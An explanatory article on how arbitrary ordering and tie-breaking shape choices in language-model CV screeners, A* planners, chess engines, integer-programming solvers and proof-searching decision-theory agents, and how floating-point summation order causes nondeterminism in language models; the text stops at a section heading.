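# How Arbitrary Order and Tie-Breaking Decide What AI Systems Choose

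## What makes a decision depend on order?

A decision depends on order if it changes when someone rearranges the options, the steps of a search or the steps of a calculation, even though nothing relevant to the choice has changed. This is rarely intended, but it happens in route planners, programs that search for mathematical proofs, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many organisations now use these models to compare documents, products and people.

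In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models as CV screeners. They began with CVs that met every requirement of a job and made variants by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, so they knew which candidate in each pair was stronger. For example, the base CV for a backend software engineer lists three years of programming in Go and some work with SQL databases, and a variant might leave out the SQL. Each model saw the pairs in both orders and could name the stronger candidate or declare a tie. All four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often, and both picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. For many pairs, the verdict changed even though only the order of the CVs was different.

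Models can also favour the option listed first. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 somewhat older models, including GPT-4o, a job description and two CVs from the same profession. Over about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured the first position. A systematic preference for options in a certain position, whatever they contain, is called position bias.

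### Scores and ties

Programs make most automatic choices by giving every option a score and returning the option with the highest score. If two options tie for the highest score, this rule doesn't determine which one to return, but the program still has to return something.

When several options tie for the highest score, which one a program returns usually depends on a detail of the code. A typical loop goes through the list and keeps the best option so far. It returns the first of the tied options if it replaces that option only for a strictly higher score, and the last if it also replaces it for an equal one. The difference can be a single character in the source code, and widely used libraries differ on it. NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, returns the first occurrence. Rust's built-in maximum returns the last, and Docs.rs' *iter-first-max 0.1.1* documents a small add-on written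 solely to return the first instead.

Software doesn't always break ties as documented. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a library many researchers use to build neural networks, *torch.argmax* returns the first of several equal maxima. But a user in the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?* gave version 1.6 a list of four zeros and got the position of the last one. Someone who replied recalled that version 1.7 fixed this. In the numerical library Eigen, the tied item returned could depend on the number of processor threads or the use of a graphics chip, until a contributor's change, *Modify tensor argmin/argmax to always return first occurence*, made it always the first.

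A tie-break rule is whatever decides between options with equal scores. It may be designed, as a lottery is, but picking the first option found is more often an accident that nobody noticed.

Exact ties are common when scores are coarse, such as whole-number costs or marks out of five. They are rare when scores run to many decimal places, but order can still affect the choice if there is a near tie, where two options' scores are so close that a small irrelevant influence decides between them.

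### How a language model arrives at a choice

To compare two CVs, a language model takes in a single text, the prompt, which contains the instruction and both CVs, rather than looping over a list of candidates. It produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) explain in their lecture notes *Text Models*, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable token. This happens when a setting called temperature is zero. At higher temperatures, the program draws tokens at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often.

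Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, ended their CV-comparison prompt by asking for only a name. The choice then depends on the probabilities the model gives to the first token of each name. Suppose it gives "Ashley" 51% and "Emily" 49%. Greedy decoding returns Ashley every time, while sampling at temperature one, which uses those probabilities unchanged, returns Ashley about half the time.

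The model computed both probabilities from the whole prompt, including the order of the CVs. Order can therefore shift the scores themselves, even without a tie.

### Input order, search order, computation order

Input order is the order in which options appear in a prompt or list. The hiring experiments varied this order, and it is by far the most studied kind of order in language models.

Search order is the order in which a program explores possibilities. A planner looking for the cheapest delivery route often cannot examine every route, so it follows one branch and then another. If two routes cost the same, it will often choose the one on the branch it tried first. Order can also matter a great deal without a tie. If the planner runs out of time, it has to choose from the routes it has found so far, even if it would have found a better one later.

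Computation order is the order in which the hardware adds numbers. It can change the result of a sum because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model's scores come from very long sums, and regrouping them usually changes only the last few digits. That is enough to change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores, and one changed token can change the rest of the answer. The Thinking Machines post of the same title, which the thread discusses, notes that commercial language-model services do produce varying output at temperature zero in practice.

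### Merit plus a bonus for position

Yin and colleagues use a toy example to show how an option's position can outweigh a model's preference. Option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Option a therefore wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and b wins by 5.3 to 5 when the order is reversed. They call a preference fragile if it is real but a change of order can reverse it. They offer the numbers as an aid to intuition and do not claim that a model contains such tidy quantities.

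Suppose that, across many pairs, the merit gap (the first-listed option's merit minus the second's) is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that being listed first again adds 0.2. The first option wins whenever the gap is above −0.2. The range from −0.2 to 1 covers 1.2 of the total length of 2, so the first option wins 60% of the time, compared with 50% without the bonus.

If the two options swap places, an option that leads by more than 0.2 still wins. If they are within 0.2 of each other, whichever comes first wins. Gaps between −0.2 and 0.2 cover 0.4 of a range of length 2, so order decides 20% of all choices. The worse option comes first in half of those cases, so it wins 10% of all choices, but it is never worse by more than 0.2.

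If every pair is equally likely to appear in either order, the share of choices that change after a swap is at least twice the difference between the first-place share and 50%. This minimum does not require the even spread. A first-place share of 60% therefore implies that a swap would change at least one decision in five, and Rozado's 63.5% implies at least 27%.

The effect of order also depends heavily on how close the options are. If the bonus stays at 0.2 but the gaps range only from −0.5 to 0.5, the first option wins 70% of the time and order decides 40% of choices. If no gap exceeds 0.2, the first option always wins. The same chooser with the same bonus can therefore look steady on questions with one clearly right answer and erratic when picking between two good CVs.

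*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested deliberately equal candidates, using pairs of CVs that were identical except that one lacked a final block on community activities and interests. Of nine open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), seven declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs when allowed to. When the instructions forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose the candidate who came first. The forced choices also produced what looked like severe ethnic discrimination, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator. This apparent bias disappeared when ties were allowed.

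*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the same readiness to declare ties in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Given four copies of one application under different names, the models declared a tie every time. Vohra and Ravikiran left out a version that forbade ties because they reasoned that position would then be the only systematic influence on the answers. When the applications differed in quality, the first-listed of the four candidates gained 0.11 of a place in the rankings, a much smaller effect than Roy and colleagues found with pairs.

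Letting a model declare a tie doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) let an earlier group of models abstain when two CVs listed the same qualifications, but the models did not reliably abstain. This may be because the CVs differed in wording and in signals of race and gender, so they could get slightly different scores even though the candidates were equally qualified.

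### Swaps, flips and labels

The basic check for order dependence is the swap test, which runs the same comparison twice, reversing the order of the two options the second time. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen option changes after the swap. It is 20% in the worked example above.

A flip rate can be high even when the overall figures show no preference for either position. Yin and colleagues sorted CVs into four tiers of quality and paired CVs of similar merit within each tier. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose the first CV in all 192 comparisons in the best tier and the second CV in all 192 comparisons in the weakest. Across those two tiers, it chose the first CV exactly 50% of the time, which looks neutral even though every choice followed the order. In the bonus model, this means the bonus changed sign with the quality of the candidates.

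The effect of an option's position is also easy to confuse with that of its label, the letter or number attached to it. A model can favor a label wherever it appears in the list. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and showed each pair in both orders, the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time; 12 of the 22 had a statistically significant preference for A and two for B. Prompts usually print A before B, so a model that always answers "A" may be following the letter or the place, and an ordinary swap test does not distinguish between them. He, Zheng and Han (2026), in *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, separate the two by exchanging the labels while leaving the texts in place. A model will then choose a different text if it follows the letter, but not if it follows the place.

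For questions with a correct answer, testers can also measure the accuracy spread. They move the correct answer to each position in turn, record the model's accuracy each time, and subtract the lowest accuracy from the highest. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, did this with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. With five solved examples in the prompt and no step-by-step reasoning, the spread was 56.9 percentage points for the very small model Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2.

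Often the options are outputs of AI systems. Developers rank models using judge models, which are language models that decide which of several outputs is better, so a judge with a position bias can distort the ranking. A common precaution is to run each comparison twice with the positions swapped and average the results, as Tan and colleagues did with pairs of CVs in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026). Averaging stops either candidate from benefiting from its position. However, a judge that always picks the first option then gives each candidate a score of one half, the same as a judge that finds the two equally good.

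## When does search order change what a planner or solver returns?

Exact search programs guarantee a best answer if they run to the end. Unlike a language model's scores, the length of a route doesn't depend on when the program examines it. Search order still affects how long the search takes, which of several tied answers the program returns, and how good the answer is if time runs out.

### Two equally short routes

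A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a lowest-cost route. It keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored from. Each place has a score f = g + h, where g is the lowest cost found so far for getting there from the start, and h is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A* repeatedly removes the place with the lowest f from the list and expands it, which means adding its neighbours to the list. It stops when it removes the goal. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns a lowest-cost route.

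A program searches a three-by-three grid for a route from the bottom left square to the top right. The centre square is a wall, and each step has length 1. The two shortest routes, one along the left and top edges and the other along the bottom and right edges, both take four steps. The program sets h to the number of rows and columns still to cross, and adds neighbours to its list in the order up, right, down, left. If squares tie on f, it takes the one with the lowest h, and if they still tie, the one that has been on the list longest.

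1. The program expands the start and adds the square above it and the square to its right. Both have g = 1, h = 3 and f = 4.
2. These two tie on both f and h. The upper square went on the list first, so the program expands it and adds the top-left corner, with g = 2, h = 2 and f = 4.
3. The corner ties on f with the square to the right of the start but has a lower h. The program expands the corner and adds the top-middle square, with g = 3 and h = 1.
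4. The program expands the top-middle square, adds the goal, takes it off the list and returns the route up, up, right, right.

How the program broke the tie in step 2 determined the route. If the code added the right-hand neighbour before the upper one, or took the newest of the tied squares, the program would return right, right, up, up. Both routes are optimal, so the guarantee still holds. But it depends on keeping every candidate, so it doesn't extend to methods such as beam search that keep only a fixed number of partial answers.

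Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, who introduced A* in 1968, told programmers to "resolve ties arbitrarily", but always in favor of a goal node. In *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, Asai and Fukunaga (2017) describe how little attention later textbooks and papers gave to tie-breaking.

Tied answers are equally good only by the measure the programmer chose. In one of Asai and Fukunaga's test problems, trucks deliver packages and the aim is to save fuel, so only driving counts against a plan. Two plans that use the same amount of fuel tie, even if one also loads and unloads a package that nobody needs moved. The planner can return either plan, depending on its tie-breaking rule.

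### The effect on running time

A* must expand every place whose f is below the cost of the optimal route, and it never expands one whose f is above it. The tie-break rule determines how many places with f equal to that cost A* expands before it reaches the goal. In many planning problems, these places make up most of the search.

Asai and Fukunaga measured the effect with the planner Fast Downward on 1,104 problems from international planning competitions. Each run had five minutes and 4 GB of memory. They used two ways of calculating h, called LM-cut and merge-and-shrink, and six rules for breaking ties on f. The table gives the number of problems solved; the figures for random choice are averages of ten runs.

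| Tie-break rule | LM-cut | Merge-and-shrink |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oldest first | 443 | 460 |
| Random | 449 | 461 |
| Newest first | 558 | 490 |
| Lowest h, then oldest | 558 | 491 |
| Lowest h, then random | 559 | 489 |
| Lowest h, then newest | 565 | 496 |

With LM-cut, expanding the newest node first solved 26% more problems than expanding the oldest first. The newest-first rule keeps following its current path, while oldest-first spreads the search over many paths. As long as f stays the same, every step with a positive cost lowers h, so newest-first behaves much like a preference for low h.

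A* returns nothing until it has an optimal plan, so the tie-break rule determined whether it returned an optimal plan or none for the extra 115 problems.

Most programmers already break ties by lowest h, and choosing the oldest or newest of the states still tied made little difference overall. But in two families of problems, one about production planning and one about computer security, newest-first sometimes needed less than a tenth as many evaluations as oldest-first. Both families contain many zero-cost actions, which create large regions where every state has the same f and the same h, so h can't be used to guide the search there.

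No standard A* tie-breaking rule is best on every problem. Fukunaga (2026), in _Expansion Counts under Standard A* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau_, compared nine rules and proved that, for every pair, each rule does worse than the other on some problems, by an arbitrarily large margin. In one example grid, the start opens onto a corridor to the goal and a dead-end chamber. If the program breaks ties by lowest h and then oldest first, it expands 10 squares. If it uses newest first instead, it enters the chamber and expands 27. Flipping the grid along its diagonal swaps the two results, because the code still checks the square above before the square to the right. The gap grows with the grid. By Fukunaga's formula, a corridor of 64 squares leads to 64 expansions under one rule and 1,026 under the other.

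Fukunaga also shows how to keep tie-breaking from affecting the amount of work. If the program multiplies h by a number below 1, and h is above zero everywhere except at the goal, the program expands the same squares under every tie-break rule. However, it has to expand every square that a lucky choice could have skipped. Order can still determine the route. On the three-by-three grid, the program would explore both sides and return whichever route reached the goal first.

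### Move order in game programs

*Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the order in which alpha-beta search examines moves changes its efficiency but not the value it returns. Suppose a chess program scores each move on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. It first examines move A, which has two replies, leading to positions scored 3 and 5, so A is worth 3. It then examines move B and finds a reply that leads to a score of 2. B can't be worth more than 2, so alpha-beta search skips the other replies to B. If the program had started with B, it would have had to examine all the replies to B, but it would still have scored the current position at 3.

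Search order can still change the move. Suppose a third move, C, is worth 3, the same as A. The program plays whichever of the two it searches first.

Keeping the last of several tied options instead of the first is unsafe here, though it is harmless in an ordinary list. After scoring A at 3, the program stops examining C as soon as it finds a reply that leads to 3, since C can no longer beat A. This establishes only that C is worth at most 3. If the next reply would have led to a score of 1, a program that let C replace A on an equal score would play a much worse move.

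A good order also lets the program look further ahead in the time it has. Programs therefore try captures early, since these often refute the opponent's last move. *Complete Implementation of WXF Chinese Chess Rules* (2024) reports that a small teaching engine for Western chess completed a search three moves deep in two minutes without this ordering and nine moves deep with it, counting each side's moves separately.

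Searching deeper can change the choice. Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, reproduces part of the log of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On move 37 of the second game, a queen move still ranked first after the tenth round of deepening, with a score of 55. In the eleventh round its score fell to 32, and Deep Blue switched to a bishop move that scored 37. If Deep Blue had been slower and run out of time after ten rounds, it would have played the queen move.

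Modern engines such as Stockfish also use move order to decide how deeply to search each move. *Chess AI* (2021) describes late move reductions, which search later moves in the list less deeply on the assumption that the better moves come first. If a late move scores surprisingly well, the engine searches it again at full depth. But suppose a sacrifice pays off only on the eighth move, and the engine searches it only six moves ahead because it is late in the list. The engine may then reject the sacrifice, though it would have found the payoff if the sacrifice had come first. Order can therefore change the value the engine assigns to a position, as well as its choice between equal moves. The effect would disappear with unlimited depth, which no engine has in a timed game.

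### Deep Blue's rook move

Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue made a rook move that lost immediately. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that it had been calculating a move to prolong the game when a bug made it play a random one instead. In his book *Behind Deep Blue*, Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of its builders, also blamed a bug. According to passages quoted in Hyatt's thread, the same bug had cost the program a pawn in a training match and was related to how it managed its time.

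Kasparov didn't know this. Boyd writes in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* that Kasparov spent the evening analysing the move with his own chess computer. He concluded that Deep Blue had been trying to tempt him into a long losing line, and took the blunder as a sign of how deeply it could search.

There is good evidence for the bug, but some later accounts also suggest that the move cost Kasparov the match, which is doubtful. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. In their match report, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat describe Kasparov as confident after the first game and shocked in the second, when the bishop move made him suspect human help. The rook move also wasn't a tie-break, although TIME describes the glitch as a random choice made with no clear preference. In Hsu's account, the program was already going to play a different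 rook move.

### Shuffling the rows of an integer program

Integer programming deals with problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many nurses to put on each shift. The user writes the problem as a table, with a column for each decision and a row for each constraint, such as a minimum of two nurses on Monday night. Shuffling the rows or columns doesn't change the problem.

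A solver usually begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier. If the answer is 2.5 nurses, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most two nurses and another with at least three, then repeats the process on each. It discards any version that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far, so if two rosters cost the same, it may return whichever it finds first. Some solvers also stop by default once they have proved that their answer is within a small margin of the best, so search order can also decide which of two nearly equal solutions they return.

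Shuffling affects this process because several decisions may look equally good to split on, and because the simplified problem may have several equally good solutions. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) lists both as ways a shuffle can change a solver's behaviour. A different first split produces different subproblems, which contain ties of their own. Fischetti and Monaci (2014), in *Exploiting erraticism in search*, call tree search a "chaotic amplifier" for this reason.

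The resulting differences can be large. Danna drew attention to them in 2008 with a problem called 10teams, which the solver CPLEX finished in 0.41 seconds on a Linux computer and 41.39 seconds on one running AIX, with identical settings. In *When Solvers Get Moody* (2026), Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues recount this case and report a much larger test. They ran the solver SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems from a public library, with a limit of four hours per run. Between runs they changed only the random seed, which also shuffled the rows and columns.

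Many problems took about the same effort in every run, but a minority varied widely. On one of these, most runs finished in well under a minute, while 11 of the 100 reached the four-hour limit. The number of subproblems explored ranged from 2,837 to almost 3.8 million. Neither a problem's size nor its average running time fully explained how much it varied.

Another problem was listed as unsolved when the researchers began. Two of the 100 runs found a solution and proved it optimal, one in 123 seconds and the other in nearly three hours. Someone who tried the problem only once would very probably have concluded that four hours was not enough.

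Unlike A*, an integer programming solver that runs out of time can usually return the best solution it has found so far. It also reports a gap, which is the difference between the cost of that solution and the lowest cost it has not yet ruled out. Adegbindin and colleagues found that the final gap could also vary between runs. This is limited evidence about the quality of the answers, because a solver with a large gap may have a poor solution, or it may have the best one and not yet have proved it.

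Gurobi, which makes a widely used commercial solver, tells its customers that changing the seed alone can make performance vary, and suggests running the same model many times to measure how much. Fischetti and Monaci exploit this variation with a method they call bet-and-run, which makes several short runs from randomised starting conditions and completes only the most promising one. Lodi, Fischetti and colleagues (2015) instead used several of the equally good solutions to the simplified problem within a single algorithm, and found that this could make the solver steadier and faster.

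## When does search order change what a proof-searching agent does?

In planners and solvers, search order matters when answers tie or nearly tie, or when time runs out. It can do more harm in a program that chooses by proving things about its own choices. The order in which such a program considers possible payoffs can make it take $5 when it could have had $10, even if it has unlimited time and its proof system proves only true sentences. For one simple class of these programs, a theorem predicts which action they take.

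These programs belong to decision theory, which uses them to define precisely what it means to choose the best action. Most of them need an imaginary device to work.

### An agent that reasons about its own choice

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 for situations where the world responds to how an agent decides as well as to what it does. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second box holding $1,000. An updateless agent works out what would follow if its decision procedure produced a given action, including the effect on anyone who has predicted that procedure.

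*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives a precise version of the theory. The agent is a program inside a larger program, the universe, which computes a payoff. The agent has the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, of a sentence of the form "if I take action a, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. To search for proofs, it uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a given sentence has a proof. Slepnev's agent also begins with a safety rule, but the problem is easiest to see without it.

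An agent could avoid reasoning about itself by asking what payoff the universe would give a different program that always takes action *a*. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this gives correct answers when the payoff depends only on the action. The harder method, in which the agent reasons about itself, is meant for understanding agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

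### Why it might take the $5

Suppose the universe pays $5 if the agent takes a five-dollar bill and $10 if it takes a ten. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the sentences "if I take the $10, I get $0" and "if I take the $10, I get $1,000,000" are both true. If the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, it can prove both sentences too. They are called spurious counterfactuals because their truth depends only on the agent not taking the $10, not on what taking it would pay.

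Even a sensible agent can prove such a thing about the $10 because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a proof system can prove about itself. Löb showed that Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. Proving that conditional is therefore enough to guarantee a proof of P itself.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) applies this to an agent that searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

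1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the universe does pay $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 and 2 use nothing but the source code of the agent and the universe, so Peano arithmetic can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
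5. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent proves nothing false at any step, and searching longer doesn't help because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly, because their agent needs a proof only to take the $5 and takes the $10 by default. If the agent instead looks for any proof about what both actions pay and takes the better action, its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

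Searching for short proofs first works in this universe because the honest proof is very short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) shows that this method can easily fail if the universe performs a long calculation before it pays the $10. An honest proof then has to cover the calculation, while a spurious proof in favour of the $5 can leave it out and stay about as short as before. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may therefore take the $5. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of $0 instead, the $5 is the right choice, but the agent still takes it because of the spurious proof.

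### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly what happens when the search order is simple and the agent knows it. The actions are numbered from 1 to n. For each action, the agent goes down a fixed list of possible payoffs, uses the oracle to check whether there is a proof that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff that has one. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, or the highest-numbered of these if several tie. The true payoff of each action always has a proof.

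What the agent does depends only on two numbers for each action, its true payoff and the first payoff on its list. If there is a proof that the agent avoids an action, every payoff for that action is provable, and the agent records whichever it checks first. Otherwise, only the true payoff is provable, and the agent records that.

Say that one payoff beats another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the action with the higher number. The theorem uses three definitions:

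- Action a is *above* action b if a's true payoff beats b's true payoff.
- Action a *dominates* action b if a's true payoff and a's first-searched payoff both beat b's first-searched payoff.
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The theorem is that exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it.

The agent never takes an unsafe action. Suppose a is unsafe because a worse action b dominates it. If there were a proof that the agent avoids a, the agent would record the first payoff it searches for a. For b it would record either the true payoff or the first one it searches, and both are higher than the payoff recorded for a, so it would avoid a. Peano arithmetic can prove this argument, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent avoids a. Since it proves only true sentences, the agent does avoid a. A similar argument covers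 an action that fails to dominate a better one.

There is exactly one safe action, meaning one that wins its pairing with every other action. In each pair, the worse action wins if it dominates the better one, and otherwise the better one wins. Two actions can't both be safe, because one would lose to the other. At least one is always safe, because the pairings never form a cycle as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

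### Five or ten, depending on the numbering

Return to the two bills, and suppose the agent starts at $0 when it searches for the payoff of either one.

If the $5 is action 1 and the $10 is action 2, the $10 is above the $5. The first payoff searched for each is $0, and the $10 wins the tie, so the $5 doesn't dominate it. The $10 is therefore safe, and the agent takes it.

If the action numbers are swapped, the $10 is still above the $5, but the $5 is now action 2 and wins the tie between the two zeros. Its true payoff is also more than $0, so it dominates the $10. The $10 is therefore unsafe, and the agent takes the $5.

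If there were a proof that the agent avoids the $10, the agent would record $0 for the $10 bill. It would record either $5 or $0 for the $5 bill, and in both cases it would take the $5, because ties now go to the $5. A proof that the agent avoids the $10 would therefore make the agent avoid it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. With the original numbering, the argument fails because the agent would take the $10 if it recorded $0 for both bills.

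The table applies the definitions to other starting points.

| First payoff searched for the $5 | First payoff searched for the $10 | Choice if the $10 is action 2 | Choice if the $10 is action 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| $5 | $5 | $10 | $5 |
| $5 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $0 | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

The third row has no ties, and the agent takes the worse bill under either numbering. Even where a tie-break rule decides the choice, the tied payoffs may be ones the agent would never have received, and the real payoffs can be far apart. If there are many actions, every search starts at $0 and no payoff is negative, the agent always takes the highest-numbered action, even if that action pays nothing and another pays a million dollars.

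### Searching from the top, and playing chicken

The last row of the table suggests a remedy: start every search at the highest possible payoff and work down. Soares and Fallenstein explain why this works in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Suppose there is a proof that the agent avoids some action. Then the first sentence the agent checks about that action, that it leads to the best possible outcome, is provable. The agent must take either that action, which would contradict the proof that it avoids it, or another action that it has also proved to lead to the best outcome, in which case it actually gets that outcome. If there is no such proof about any action, there are no spurious counterfactuals to mislead the agent.

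The safety rule at the start of Slepnev's model serves the same purpose more bluntly. If there is a proof that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Vladimir Nesov devised the rule, which became known as playing chicken with the universe. If the proof system proves only true sentences, no such proof exists, because the agent would respond by taking the action and making the proved sentence false. Each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, so the order in which the agent looks through the payoffs makes no difference. Slepnev's agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and gets the million.

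If payoffs have no upper limit, the search has no highest payoff to start from. Benson-Tilsen instead puts infinity at the head of each list, which builds the chicken rule into the search order. No action really has an infinite payoff, so the agent can prove that an action has one only if it can prove that it won't take that action. It would then prefer that action to any other.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that no other starting points guarantee the best payoff. If the action with the lowest starting point starts below the best possible payoff, another action can dominate it, and the agent will then never take it, however much it pays. This argument holds when payoffs can be arbitrarily large, but a finite list allows a small exception. If the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10 and there are two actions, the agent can start action 1 at $10 and action 2 at $5 and still always do as well as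 possible, because action 1 can dominate action 2 only by paying $10.

### Is the chicken rule a solution?

Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural version for them is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

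*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack and describes a way around it. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it. One might prove from a brain scan, without first proving anything about the agent's choice, that it will picture a 5. If it chose 10, it would picture a 10, which contradicts the scan, and anything follows from a contradiction. This objection doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. If it is provable that the agent pictures only a 5 and that choosing 10 requires picturing a 10, then it is also provable that the agent doesn't choose 10. The oracle reports that proof even if no one has written it down, so the rule still applies. An agent that can examine only some proofs might miss that proof.

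The post's broader complaint is that the rule blocks one kind of contradiction but doesn't define what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This is harder to answer. In one variant, action 2 gives a middling payoff, and action 1 gives the highest payoff unless there is a proof that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gives the lowest. An agent that searches from the top down in Peano arithmetic takes action 2. It can prove that it would take action 1 only if there were a proof that it doesn't, so it can also prove that action 1 leads to the lowest payoff. But if it did take action 1, there could be no proof that it doesn't, and it would get the highest payoff.

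Soares and Fallenstein found a related weakness when the method evaluates another program's options. Suppose a program always chooses Low, which has a payoff of 1, though Med would give 2 and High would give 3. Because the program provably never chooses Med, one can prove that choosing Med leads to a payoff of 3. If the search considers Med before High, it names Med as the program's best action. Searching from the highest payoff down protects an agent only when it reasons about itself, so the order of the actions matters again when it evaluates another program.

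### The results in modal logic

Later work replaced the agent that used a fixed search order. A more general argument covers any agent that is certain to halt and learns about its actions only by asking the oracle which payoffs they provably lead to. If payoffs are unlimited and such an agent does as well as possible in every simple universe, it must in effect play chicken against each action and then take the one with the highest provable payoff. It can test any action first, and its choice of what to test next can depend only on the results of earlier tests.

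Much of this work uses provability logic, a modal logic for investigating what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). *From halting oracles to modal logic* (Fallenstein, 2015) shows how to translate an agent and its universe into formulas of this logic. In principle, an ordinary computer program can then compute what the agent does, even though the agent relies on an oracle that no computer could have.

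The version of the agent in this literature first searches for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, checking each action in turn, then does the same for the second-best outcome, and so on. It needs no separate chicken rule. In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein proves that this agent does at least as well as any rival in the same logical framework if the payoff provably depends only on the action taken and the agent's proof system is strong enough to prove what the rival does and what payoff it gets. According to a comment on the post, the result should also hold for agents that play chicken explicitly.

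The first condition excludes many of the problems that updateless decision theory was meant for, in which other agents try to prove what this one will do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that Peano arithmetic may be too weak to prove what any action leads to in such settings, and that the method also has trouble when outcomes are random. Researchers have continued to study proof-searching agents that face each other, without using oracles. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean 4 to verify results about programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

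## Why can a language model answer one prompt differently without random sampling?

The agents in the previous section always make the same choice if they search in the same order, because a proof either exists or doesn't. A language model can produce different texts from the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the program always picks the highest-scoring token. The hardware computes each token's score by adding rounded numbers, and the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which users cannot see or control. These small differences can change which token scores highest.

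### Rounding and near ties

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. The score of the token "know" is the sum of 10.0 and four terms of 0.04, and the token "have" scores 10.1.

- If the computer starts with the 10.0 and adds the first 0.04, it gets 10.04, which it rounds back to 10.0. The other three contributions disappear in the same way, so "know" scores 10.0 and "have" wins.
- If the computer adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.16. Adding 10.0 gives 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2, so "know" wins.

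Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a real case with the same two words. On one hardware set-up, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know". The model ran in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

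### How other people's requests change the order

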